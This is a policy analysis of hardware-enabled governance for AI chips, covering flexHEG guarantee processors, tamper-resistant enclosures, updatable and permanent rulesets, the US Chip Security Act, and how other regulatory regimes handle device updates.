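Petrie and Aarne prefer to put the guarantee processor on the path that data and instructions take into the chip, a position they call an interlock. If the processor relied on the accelerator's own counters instead, it would have to trust the accelerator. An interlocked processor can treat the accelerator as a black box, which makes the design easier to adapt to new chips. It can also control the size of a cluster by encrypting outgoing data so that only approved chips can read it.

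An interlock has to keep up with the traffic. Petrie and Aarne estimate that encrypting and authenticating one byte takes about 75 operations. An H100 can do 1.98 × 10¹⁵ 8-bit operations per second and exchanges up to 900 gigabytes per second with neighbouring accelerators. Encrypting all of that traffic would take:

900 × 10⁹ × 75 ÷ (1.98 × 10¹⁵) ≈ 3.4% of the chip's computing power

| Traffic to encrypt | Data rate on an H100 | Share of computing power |
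|---|---|---|
| To the wider network | 128 GB/s | 0.5% |
| Between neighbouring accelerators | 900 GB/s | 3.4% |
| To and from the chip's main memory | 3,000 GB/s | 11.4% |

Dedicated circuits could do this work more efficiently. An interlock at the network connection adds the least overhead, but it can't detect work that stays within one server. Ansari considers it an open question how much performance a chip would lose if all its traffic passed through a guarantee processor. These estimates only partly answer that question because they exclude any delay the interlock adds.

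The processor can also check the accelerator's arithmetic by repeating a random sample of it. Petrie and Aarne suggest making it as powerful as one of the 192 main computing blocks on an NVIDIA Blackwell chip, so that it could repeat about one operation in 192. If a developer falsified 1,000 operations, the chance that the sample missed all of them would be:

(1 − 1/192)¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.5%

### How a ruleset could cap a training run

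No single chip can measure the size of a training run, but guarantee processors could add up the work by passing a record along with the data. Suppose chip A does 2,000 operations and sends the result to chip B, which does 1,000 more and sends its result back. If each chip kept only a running total, B would send back a total of 3,000, and A would add its own 2,000 to get 5,000, counting its work twice.

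In Petrie and Aarne's solution, each processor keeps a separate entry for every chip that contributed. The record then lists 2,000 for A and 1,000 for B, a total of 3,000. When new data arrives, the processor adds any missing chips and keeps the higher number for those already listed. A record covering a million chips would take about 30 megabytes, which is small compared with the gigabytes that accelerators normally exchange.

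A developer could still split a large run into smaller ones and load the result of each into the next as if it were fresh data. To limit this, the processor could require an auditor's approval to load large amounts of outside data, or delay loading it. With a cap of 10²⁶ operations per run and a three-month delay, reaching 10²⁷ would take ten runs and nine delays, or at least 27 months.

The silicon needs to provide only the processor and its ability to read the data and halt the chip. The ruleset can define the counting method, the cap and the length of the wait. If developers found a new way to disguise old results as fresh data, the signers could change the counting method without replacing any chips.

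### The enclosure

A guarantee processor is useless if the owner can cut its connections, so flexHEG also needs a physical barrier. One method is to run a fine conducting mesh through the walls of the enclosure and monitor the mesh for electrical changes. Other sensors would detect unusual voltage, temperature or radiation.

Signs of tampering that inspectors can find may be enough if the chip only has to report on its use. If the chip has to enforce rules, the enclosure must disable it before an attacker reaches the processor. Stored electrical charge could burn out vital circuits, or the chip could permanently set thousands of one-time connections so that it no longer works. The designers keep this disabling mechanism separate from the guarantee processor so that nobody can trigger it remotely.

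The enclosure is the part of flexHEG that most needs new engineering. Petrie and Aarne found only four devices on sale with the highest FIPS 140 rating, made by IBM and a company called Private Machines. They think states could probably defeat even the best current enclosures, though the cost per device is hard to estimate. The enclosure also has to let heat out. That was already difficult for the IBM 4758, which used a modest 486 processor, and an NVIDIA B200 gives off up to 1,200 watts.

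False alarms would be expensive. Cold storage or a badly handled battery change could make the IBM card erase its secrets. Smith and Weingart considered reviving such a card a basically unsolvable problem, because without its secrets a genuine card can't prove that it isn't a tampered copy. IBM's support team decided not to offer revival. An AI accelerator that destroyed itself in response to tampering couldn't be revived either, and replacing it would cost tens of thousands of dollars.

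### Ways to add it to a chip

Designers could build the guarantee processor into new accelerators, add it to existing ones or use a processor that is already there.

| Option | Possible location | Advantage | Weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated | The main chip, or a small chip beside it | Best access to data and hardest to bypass | Needs the chip designer's help and years of preparation |
| Retrofitted | Network card, server management module or spare expansion slot | Works with existing accelerators | Easier for an owner to disconnect or deceive |
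| Existing firmware | Controllers on the accelerator | Needs no new hardware | Closed designs are hard for outsiders to audit |

NVIDIA reportedly puts 10 to 40 small processor cores on each GPU, some of which run its GPU System Processor. New firmware might turn one of these cores into a guarantee processor, but NVIDIA would have to sign that firmware. Petrie and Aarne therefore consider the network card the best option for outside developers. It handles the traffic between servers, and Amazon already uses its own network cards as a security boundary in its data centres. Developers wouldn't necessarily need NVIDIA's help, but data-centre operators would have to agree to install the new card.

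### Progress by 2026

Petrie and Aarne wanted flexHEG to be ready for large-scale deployment by 2027, in time for the data centres that companies planned to build before 2030. They proposed four research projects, on the enclosure, the processor, the record of computations and the automatic checking of rules. Their estimates for these projects total roughly 50 to 90 person-years, not including the work of combining the parts. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* expresses hope that AI programming tools will make it cheaper to keep the checks up to date, but these tools would help less with physical engineering.

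The prototype that Petrie and Aarne mention measures power use in detail from outside the accelerator. An owner can't easily falsify these measurements without altering the hardware. But Ansari notes that power readings alone can't distinguish AI training from other heavy computing, such as climate simulation. The prototype tests only this one source of evidence, not the interlock or the enclosure.

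In April 2026 Ansari still placed flexHEG, like Petrie's off-switch, among mechanisms that need research and development. A design at that stage is unlikely to be in large data centres by 2027. A firmware version with weaker security could arrive sooner, and the flexHEG reports predict that early versions will compromise on security and the range of rules they can enforce.

### The baseline ruleset

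An updatable ruleset exposes owners to whatever rules the signers agree on. Some flexHEG proposals would therefore make parts of the ruleset permanent, to limit the signers as well as the owners.

A baseline ruleset limits the signers by guaranteeing some use of the chip after its current ruleset or licence expires. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, compare it to a bill of rights. The baseline could allow any work on a small cluster with slow external links, or particular models that the authorities had previously approved as safe. A hospital could then keep analysing scans while the signers argued about the next release. States might also be more willing to give up a veto if they knew their chips would never stop working completely.

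Any mistakes in the baseline would be permanent too. Suppose the baseline allows groups of up to 64 chips, but the code that checks for outside links overlooks one type of connection. An owner with 10,000 chips could let the current ruleset expire, run the chips under the baseline in about 156 groups, and then join the groups through the overlooked connection. Expiry normally forces owners to accept new rules, but here it would let them avoid those rules.

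Petrie and Aarne call this a major downside because nobody could patch a security flaw in the fallback without the users' cooperation. Owners have little reason to fix a fallback that allows too much, so the flaws that worry regulators most are also the most likely to last.

A permanent approval carries a similar risk, because the authorities can't withdraw it if people later discover how to misuse the model. Deciding how much the baseline should allow is also hard. Expiry puts little pressure on owners if the baseline is generous, but a very strict baseline protects them little more than a complete shutdown would.

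### Rules about future rules

Dalrymple's original concept went further and let a ruleset restrict later rulesets. For example, a permanent rule could forbid any update that made the chip report to an authority. Owners then wouldn't have to trust future signers to respect their privacy.

Numerical restrictions of this kind are fairly easy because the core can compare a number in a new ruleset with a permanent minimum or maximum. A ban on reporting is much harder to define. If the core rejected any ruleset that sends out usage data, the signers could instead require a fresh licence every hour, issued in reply to a random number from the chip. The chip would send no usage data, but the licence issuer would still learn which chips were running and when.

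The core also could not check every possible rule, because Rice's theorem implies that no procedure can correctly decide for every program whether it will ever behave in a certain way. The designers would have to write rules in a restricted language so that the core could analyse their effects. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* says that this language must be general enough for useful rules and simple enough to show what counts as a backdoor. The permanent code that applies the restrictions would also have to be correct from the start.

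The report concludes that restricting future updates is probably not feasible in early versions, and that the people who set the rules might refuse to accept such limits anyway. To protect privacy, it suggests using flexHEG only for verification, perhaps with voluntary commitments by owners, and never forcing updates. This protects owners without a permanent rule language, but it gives up the power to impose new rules.

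### Ratchets and temporary commitments

A ratchet is a rule that lets restrictions become looser but never tighter, which protects owners from new demands. Designers could achieve nearly the same effect by making updates voluntary, since owners would normally install only those that benefited them. Aarne and Petrie describe a case where a ratchet might make sense. After a serious AI incident, governments could start with chips that block all large workloads, then add exceptions as they learned which workloads were safe.

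Under a ratchet, the signers can't respond to new dangers with stricter rules or force anyone to fix a flaw that permits too much. As algorithms improve, the cap would need to fall to keep a dangerous capability out of reach, but a ratchet would let it only stay the same or rise. Signers could still offer incentives, such as combining a fix with a new permission. Newer firmware could also block a chip from sharing advanced models with chips that hadn't updated.

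Owners could instead bind themselves for a limited time. In the flexHEG reports, a binding commitment is a ruleset that an owner accepts voluntarily and can't remove until a set date. Two rivals could make the same commitment for six months and renew it well before it ended, so each would have warning if the other planned to leave. The end date would limit how long a flaw could last, but it would also limit how long the protection lasted.

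| Permanent element | Whom it protects | What it prevents |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline ruleset | Owners, from a complete shutdown | Forced repair of the fallback, or withdrawal of the uses it allows |
| Rules about future rules | Owners and outvoted states, from abusive rulesets | Any later rule that the restriction excludes, even a useful one |
| Ratchet | Owners, from tighter rules | Stricter rules and forced repair |
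| Binding commitment | Other parties, from the owner | Early withdrawal by the owner |

### Why the core tends to grow

FlexHEG needs a little more hardware than the five parts of the core. Rulesets that expire need a trustworthy clock or cycle counter, and licences tied to a random number need a reliable source of randomness. The interlock needs fast encryption circuits, and the enclosure needs sensors and a way to disable the chip. Most of these additions are small and do one job, so engineers can test or verify them separately.

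Permanent rules would add much more code to the core. A baseline that allows small clusters needs permanent code to identify the chips in a cluster and measure their outside links. Rules about future rules need a permanent interpreter for the rule language. Suppose every thousand lines of carefully checked permanent code have a 1% chance of containing a usable flaw. The chance of at least one such flaw would then be 2% in a 2,000-line core and 18% in a 20,000-line core.

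Even a small core could become obsolete if its cryptography stops being safe. Ansari cites the Confidential Computing Consortium, an industry group, which warns that a broken cryptographic method built into hardware can only be fixed by replacing the hardware. IBM reduced this risk by putting most of its cryptographic code in flash. A governance core could require every update to be signed under two unrelated schemes, so that a forger would have to break both, but the second scheme would make the core larger.

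### One flaw beneath every rule

A shared core can make failures less likely overall but more likely to affect every feature at once. Suppose a chip has five hardwired features, each with an independent 2% chance of a serious flaw. The chance that at least one fails is 9.6%, but the chance that all five fail is only about three in a billion. If the same five features depend on one core with a 2% chance of a flaw, there is a 2% chance that all five fail together.

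On average, the same number of features fail with a shared core as with separate features. The shared core is worse if the features are meant to back each other up, for example if a use meter is supposed to detect owners who defeat a networking limit. But separate features would rarely be independent, since they would probably use the same boot ROM and signature check. The core also lets engineers repair mistakes in the rules above it, which would contain most of the code.

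The three designs for on-chip metering that Ansari compares also differ in what they make permanent.

| Design | Permanent part | Changeable part | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thousands of security blocks | Blocks and public keys | When to issue licences, and for how much use | No single boundary to protect |
| Guarantee processor in an enclosure | Core and enclosure | Almost any rule about what the processor can observe | Single point of failure |
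| Existing performance counters | Counting circuits | Limits and the firmware that reads the counters | Firmware can access the counters |

Ansari's preference for counters in domestic regulation and enclosed guarantee processors in international agreements seems sensible, because it reserves the slower and more expensive design for cases where the owner may be a state. This judgement rests on published designs, not on tests of competing chips. A designer might also combine two of the designs, with a guarantee processor making the decisions and many small blocks across the chip carrying out the halt. That would make the halt harder to disable, but a mistake in the processor would still affect every block.

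For rival states, a flaw in the core could be worse than having no enforcement. Aarne and Petrie model two powers that must decide whether to keep an agreement on AI. They set the value of keeping it at 1 and the value of both losing the race and a catastrophe at 0. Let V be the value of winning the race, D the chance of catastrophe if they race, and W the chance that the first to break the agreement wins if there is no catastrophe. Keeping the agreement is the better choice when:

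V × (1 − D) × W < 1

In their example, V is 1.5 and D is 10%, so the agreement is stable while W is below 74%. If the chips only verify, a rival that detects a violation can respond at once, which keeps W close to 50%. If the chips enforce rules, a state that secretly defeats the core can advance quickly while its rival's chips still follow the rules. If this raises W to 90%, the left side becomes about 1.2 and the state gains by breaking the agreement.

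The model leaves out a great deal, including partial violations, since each power in it either keeps the agreement or secretly breaks it. Verification alone also has its own danger, because both powers would own unrestricted chips that they could use for forbidden work as soon as the agreement collapsed. Aarne and Petrie still think verification would probably be more stable, partly because it is hard to rule out a software flaw that unlocks huge numbers of chips at once. Signers could patch such a flaw if it was in the ruleset and the update path still worked, but they could not patch one in the core.

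### A platform that invites other uses

A general enforcement platform could outlast the purpose for which governments agreed to it. A guarantee processor might need only a new ruleset to become a location tracker, which a hardwired networking limit can't become. CNAS presents this flexibility as an advantage because governments could install the mechanisms first and use them later, when new threats appeared, but a buyer could reasonably see it as a reason not to accept the chip.

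*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* acknowledges significant potential for abuse, since whoever sets the rules gains great power at very little cost. The uses it describes include checking where chips are, what data trained a model, how the model performs in tests and who may run it. An agreement might start with only one of these. The focus of US export rules shifted from link speeds to the identity of remote customers in about four years, which suggests that governments would use the flexibility.

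As safeguards, Aarne and Petrie propose that governments put the enforcement features only in specialised AI chips, require several states to approve each rule, and write limits into national law. They also argue that verification without enforcement gives governments little new power, because an owner would know what each request would reveal and could refuse it. But the owner may have little real choice if a government can punish refusal, and requiring several states to agree protects owners only against purposes those states don't share.

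The wiring of the core can set a simpler permanent limit. If the guarantee processor receives only counts of operations and no copy of the data, no later ruleset can make it read the data. Inspectors could confirm this by examining sample chips, without defining "surveillance" in a formal language. The flexHEG design already uses wiring this way to keep the self-destruct circuit out of the guarantee processor's reach. But a processor that receives less data could not support many of the rules that make flexHEG attractive, such as checks on training data. The parties would have to decide before manufacture which of those rules to give up permanently.

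## How laws treat updates to regulated devices

A law on chip features can require a specific design, such as a fixed circuit that limits fast links to 64 chips. It can instead require a result, such as the exporter being able to show which country each chip is in, and leave the method open.

Design rules, which require a named part, are easy to inspect because an examiner only has to confirm that the part is present. But a law that requires a particular circuit commits makers to silicon over firmware, and legislators have to amend it if engineers find something better. Under a rule that specifies only the result, the maker will usually choose the cheapest method, which tends to be software or firmware.

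A rule that specifies a result can still push makers towards hardwired features if its standard is strict. Ordinary software would not meet a requirement that the feature withstand an owner who can open the chip. The 2022 US export rule, for example, gave NVIDIA a reason to make its reduced link speed permanent. A fixed feature suits a rule that tests the chip once, on the day of export, but if the result has to hold for five years while attackers look for flaws, the maker needs a way to repair the feature.

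### The wording of the Chip Security Act

The Chip Security Act started close to a design rule and has moved towards a result rule. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Chip Security Act* (2025) would have required exporters to fit AI chips with mechanisms "that implement location verification" within 180 days of enactment. The bill's sponsor, Bill Huizenga, offered a later version for the annual defence bill in the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026). That version would require a mechanism that "enables reliable verification" of whether someone has illegally diverted the chip to a destination of concern, but the chip itself would no longer have to report its location.

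Both versions define a chip security mechanism as one enabled by software, firmware or hardware, or a physical security mechanism. The 2026 version adds examples:

- periodic audits or inventories at the customer's site
- periodic attestations from a US-headquartered company or another reliable body that it can account for all its chips
- a location check that times messages to a trusted server, using secure software or firmware
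- any other method that the Secretary of Commerce finds gives "significant confidence"

Here, an attestation is a statement by a company, not the signed report that a chip generates about its own firmware. An exporter could therefore use either of the first two methods for chips that have no governance feature.

The Secretary of Commerce picks the mechanism, after consulting three other departments and the public, and may set different requirements for different regions and companies. The techniques must be "feasible and appropriate" on the date of enactment, even though the requirement can start up to a year later. This protects chipmakers from having to use technology that doesn't exist yet. It also practically rules out new circuits in the first stage, since Petrie and Aarne expect such circuits to take one to four years to reach all leading designs.

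Another clause provides that nothing in the act directs Commerce to require a kill switch, a geofence (a limit on where a chip will work) or a location check that needs physical changes to hardware. This addresses much of NVIDIA's objection to hard-coded controls, but it doesn't ban Commerce from requiring them, and Commerce would keep its other enforcement powers. The 2025 bill, by contrast, directed Commerce to study ways to modify the functions of illegally acquired chips.

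The table shows the latest date for each step if the 2026 version became law on 31 December 2026.

| Step | Time allowed | Latest date |
|---|---|---|
| Report to Congress on the mechanisms Commerce plans to propose | 210 days | 29 July 2027 |
| Proposed regulations | 270 days | 27 September 2027 |
| Final rule and first requirement for exported chips | 1 year | 31 December 2027 |
| First assessment of enhanced mechanisms | 2 years | 31 December 2028 |
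| Requirement for enhanced mechanisms, if Commerce wants one | 2 years after the assessment | 31 December 2030 |

The deadlines affect the choice between silicon and firmware more than the definition does. One year is enough to write firmware or organise inspections, and four years would also be enough to develop new circuits if chip designers started early. But the 2025 bill obliged Commerce to require any further mechanisms it judged appropriate, while the 2026 version only permits it to do so. A designer might therefore not want to spend money on circuits that the government may never require.

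Rehman, who has no legal training, objects that four years is far too long given how quickly AI advances, and that operators could move incriminating equipment before a scheduled inspection. The first objection is weaker for firmware because the deadlines are upper limits, so Commerce could act sooner.

The final rule may require a report to Commerce if a mechanism still can't confirm that a chip is where it should be after a "reasonable time" to verify or repair it. A few weeks might be enough for a firmware repair, but the owner of a chip with a faulty fixed circuit would have to replace the chip or switch to another method, such as inspections. The amendment doesn't specify who may sign a new version of a mechanism or whether Commerce has to approve it first.

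### Supporters, industry and CSET's assessment

Huizenga, a Republican, leads the bill in the House with Bill Foster, a Democrat, and Tom Cotton, a Republican, leads the Senate version. FDD Action (2026), an advocacy group that supports the bill, argues that the bill would make export controls more effective and advanced chips harder for China to obtain. The 2025 bill also suggested that better detection of smuggling could benefit sellers by letting the United States loosen its controls and send larger shipments to partner countries.

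The Semiconductor Industry Association, which includes NVIDIA, opposed the bill in March 2026 and called its tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". NVIDIA's engineers may have been less doubtful. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) cites an MIT Technology Review interview in which Foster said company representatives had responded, "yeah, of course we can do this". Foster said they never put this in writing, and NVIDIA did not respond to the magazine.

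NVIDIA's later decision to require Fleet Intelligence for some foreign customers makes Foster's account more believable, at least for a rough location check. It doesn't resolve the industry's doubts about a check that must withstand tampering by the chip's owner.

In September 2026, Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) published a more detailed assessment, *Tracking AI Chips*. It compares tracking methods by their accuracy, their security, whether outsiders could verify the result, and whether a regulator could repeat it. The paper favours timed messages to trusted servers, with physical inspections to follow up suspicious results. It finds that such a system would have a "feasible but non-trivial cost" and would help by giving investigators leads and making smuggling more expensive. It also finds significant shortcomings, which CSET's three researchers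 think have had too little attention.

CSET would start with a flexible rule that lets each responsible company use the method it prefers. After a testing period, the Bureau of Industry and Security could mandate the best method or keep the rule flexible. This order suits firmware mechanisms, because companies that built their first attempt into silicon would have to keep it or persuade the bureau to accept it permanently.

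To avoid conflicts of interest, CSET recommends that a trusted third party, certified by the bureau, run the servers. The third party would then determine the location result, but the chipmaker would still sign the firmware that answers the servers' messages and so would control that half of the system.

According to Newsroom America, Foster intends to introduce a bill in the new year that would require licences to operate advanced GPUs, with a check before a chip could connect. Such a bill would need a feature that restricts the chip, which the Chip Security Act does not require.

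### The December 2026 defence bill

Huizenga also drafted an amendment to attach the act to the previous year's defence bill (U.S. House of Representatives, *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–8*, 2025). The act's prospects improved in July 2026, when the Senate's package of changes to its own defence bill was set to include it and two other export-control bills (Office of Senator Banks, *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride*, 2026). A spokesperson for China's embassy in Washington rejected "negative content about China" in the draft (Chow, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*, 2026).

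By early December, House and Senate leaders had agreed to include the three bills in the defense bill, and the remaining approval came from Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee. Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026) relays Politico's report of 3 December that Scott had signalled support for the first time. Faisal wrote the next day that Congress might release the package within days. The act was therefore very likely to be in the final bill. The House Armed Services Committee's *FY27 NDAA Resources* page lists the House bill and earlier drafts but no final text agreed with the Senate, so the act's deadlines and its clause on kill switches could still differ from Huizenga's June wording.

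### Measuring instruments: a new inspection or a trace

Laws on other devices have dealt with updates for longer. Legal metrology, the regulation of measurements used in trade, covers instruments such as petrol pumps, shop scales and electricity meters. The owners of these instruments can profit from a false reading, so regulators can't assume they are honest.

The International Organization of Legal Metrology (OIML), an intergovernmental body, sets out model software requirements for these instruments in its document D 31. National governments decide whether to adopt them. D 31 separates legally relevant software, which affects the measurement or its protection, from the rest. A maker that keeps the two properly apart can change a petrol pump's advertising screen without involving the authorities.

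D 31 describes two kinds of update for legally relevant software, verified and traced. After a verified update, nobody may use the instrument for trade until an authorised person has checked it on site and renewed its seals. A traced update needs no on-site check. The instrument checks that the new software is intact and comes from the approval holder, installs it, and records the change for the next inspector. If a check fails, the instrument keeps the old version or stops working. In both cases the maker may install only approved software.

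A traced update relies on a small fixed core, like the one proposed for AI chips. D 31 requires the instrument to contain software that nobody can update and that performs all the checks on the update.

The record includes the old and new versions, the time, the result and who supplied the update. It needs enough room for all the updates between two inspections. When the record is full, the instrument must refuse further updates until someone breaks a seal. This prevents an owner from pushing an embarrassing entry out of the log by installing many harmless updates.

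The comparison between shop scales and AI chips has limits. A dishonest shopkeeper may gain a few cents per sale, while a state might gain much more by defeating a chip's networking limit. Scales are also easier to test, since an inspector can check one in minutes with a known weight. A regulator could test a chip's use meter in a similar way, by running a job with a known number of operations, but no comparable reference test exists for "dangerous AI training".

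### Radios and the cost of an easy lock

A Wi-Fi router's software sets its frequency and power. Routers in the 5 GHz band share some frequencies with airport weather radar, and some operators had interfered with the radar by using devices with altered settings. In 2014 the US radio regulator, the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), began requiring makers of 5 GHz devices to stop outsiders from reprogramming them to exceed their approved limits.

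This rule specified a result and let the maker choose how to achieve it. It suggested methods, including signed software and codes in hardware, and the maker described its chosen method in its application for approval. This caused trouble because the cheapest way to comply was to block all firmware except the maker's own, which also blocked open-source firmware that obeyed the radio limits.

In March 2015, the FCC issued guidance that asked applicants for device approval how they prevented the installation of third-party firmware, naming DD-WRT as an example. After protests from users and developers, it revised the guidance that November to say it wanted to stop only changes that broke the radio limits. Even so, the router maker TP-Link started locking its US models in 2016. In a settlement that August over routers that could exceed their power limits, TP-Link paid $200,000 and agreed to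 work on letting customers install third-party firmware.

Linksys kept the radio limits on one of its router lines in a separate protected area, so that owners could replace the main firmware without changing those limits. This took more engineering effort than a complete lock, but users could still repair their own routers after Linksys stopped issuing updates.

Similarly, an AI chipmaker told to protect a networking limit could lock every piece of software that touches the chip, including drivers that researchers modify for lawful work. A legislator could prevent this by requiring chipmakers to protect the governance feature and forbidding locks that the feature doesn't need.

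American radio rules also sort a maker's own changes by their effect. The maker doesn't have to file anything for a change that doesn't worsen the radio's measured performance. If a change worsens the performance but leaves it within the legal limits, the maker has to file new test results. For a radio approved as software-defined, new software that changes the approved frequencies, power or type of signal needs tests and approval before the maker loads it. The maker can then send the software to radios already in use without relabelling them.

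### The Cyber Resilience Act's duty to update

The European Union's Cyber Resilience Act, passed in 2024, comes closer to requiring updatable devices. It covers most products that connect to a device or network, and its main duties apply from 11 December 2027. Makers have had to report actively exploited vulnerabilities since 11 September 2026.

The maker must ensure that security updates can address vulnerabilities, "where applicable", and must usually supply those updates free. Support must last at least five years unless people are likely to use the product for less time. Consumer products generally need automatic updates that the user can switch off, but the act's explanatory text makes allowance for professional networks, where an automatic update could interrupt important work.

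A wholly fixed governance feature might meet this duty, because the words "where applicable" leave some room. A maker has to assess the product's risks and, if it considers a requirement inapplicable, explain why in its technical documents. Almost every modern processor has a boot ROM that nobody can change, and the EU can hardly have intended to ban them all. An accelerator's firmware could also limit the effects of some flaws in a fixed circuit, for example by rejecting a harmful message before it reaches the circuit.

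A fixed licence block with no firmware in front of it would be much harder to defend legally if it wrongly accepted an attacker's commands. If the maker couldn't make the product comply, it might have to withdraw or recall it, as Intel in effect did with the Pentium. A small fixed signature check could probably comply, but a large fixed feature with its own communications would carry a serious legal risk. No European court has ruled on this yet.

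The act protects users from attackers, so it is hard to apply to a feature that restricts the user. A flaw that lets an outsider halt a chip is clearly a vulnerability, but the term may not cover a flaw that lets the owner exceed a training limit, because the owner's own security is unharmed. The duty to provide fixes might then apply when a chip wrongly blocks a use but not when it wrongly permits one.

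The Cyber Resilience Act also requires makers to supply security updates separately from changes in function where technically feasible. This could prevent a regulator from making owners accept a tighter networking limit by bundling it with urgent security fixes. The regulator would then need another way to force the update, such as an expiring licence, and a separate law to authorise it.

Products sold before 11 December 2027 are exempt from most of the Cyber Resilience Act's duties unless the maker substantially modifies them after that date. A normal security fix doesn't count as a substantial modification, but adding a usage licence might if it changed the product's intended purpose. An update meant to bring old chips under an AI rule could then also make them subject to the whole Act.

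### What an AI chip rule would have to specify

The four regimes give different answers to the questions that an updatable governance feature raises.

| | Measuring instruments (D 31) | US radio rules | Cyber Resilience Act | Chip Security Act (June 2026 text) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What may change | All but the code that checks traced updates | Software, within the approved limits or with new approval | Nearly everything, and makers must be able to fix vulnerabilities | Unspecified |
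| Who approves a change | Metrology authority | Maker, or an approval body for larger changes | Mostly the maker | Unspecified |
| Record | Log in the instrument | Maker's filings | Maker's technical documents | Optional government record of location and user |
| Devices already sold | May receive approved updates | May receive approved updates | Mostly exempt if sold before the start date | Covered only when someone exports or transfers them again |

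An AI chip rule would first have to list, by function, the parts that may change. Permission to change "the firmware" is too broad, because it could include the code that checks signatures. A ban on changing "the networking limit" is too vague, because the limit could mean the counting method, the cap or both. A usable rule would prohibit changes to the signature check, let signers change the cap within a stated range, and allow new counting code under stricter conditions.

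Whether an update needs re-approval should depend on what it changes. Suppose a chipmaker issues 12 releases a year and a regulator needs 60 days to review each one. If every release had to wait for review, every security fix would reach customers two months late. If only two releases changed the governance code, the other ten could go out immediately, with a record of each. The regulator could confirm that a release had not changed the feature by comparing hashes of the governance code and everything that loads beneath it, provided the maker had kept them separate from the rest of the code.

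Urgent repairs to the governance code need a separate approval process. A rule could let the maker release such a repair immediately, on condition that it expires after 60 days unless the regulator approves it. This would protect lawful owners from a long shutdown and limit how long a bad patch stays in use. Enforcing the expiry would require a secure clock or a licence that includes the deadline.

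A chip could store D 31's list of versions, times and signers. At 200 bytes per entry, five years of monthly updates would take only 12 kilobytes. But a chip that refused updates when its log was full could miss an urgent security fix. A running hash, like the one used in measured boot but kept in protected permanent memory, would take 48 bytes however many updates the chip received. The owner could store the full entries elsewhere, and an inspector could check them against the hash. The law would still have to require the owner to keep the entries and set a penalty for losing them.

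Chips already sold are the hardest group to cover. Under the June 2026 text, the requirement applies when someone exports a chip, re-exports it or transfers it within a foreign country, so it doesn't apply to a chip that stays with the same owner in the same place. Chips sold before the first requirement could still provide a large share of the world's AI computing power for the first year or two. Buyers would also have up to a year's warning to stock up.

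A legislator could extend the rule to these chips only through firmware, software or inspections, and would have to give owners a reason to accept it, such as continued warranty service or permission to buy more chips. The legislator would also need to decide what happens when a feature that met the standard at the time of sale is later found to have a flaw. If old chips keep their approval, owners can plan ahead, but the flawed chips stay in use. If the chips lose their approval, owners of those with hardwired features will need replacements, and the legislator would have to decide who pays for them.
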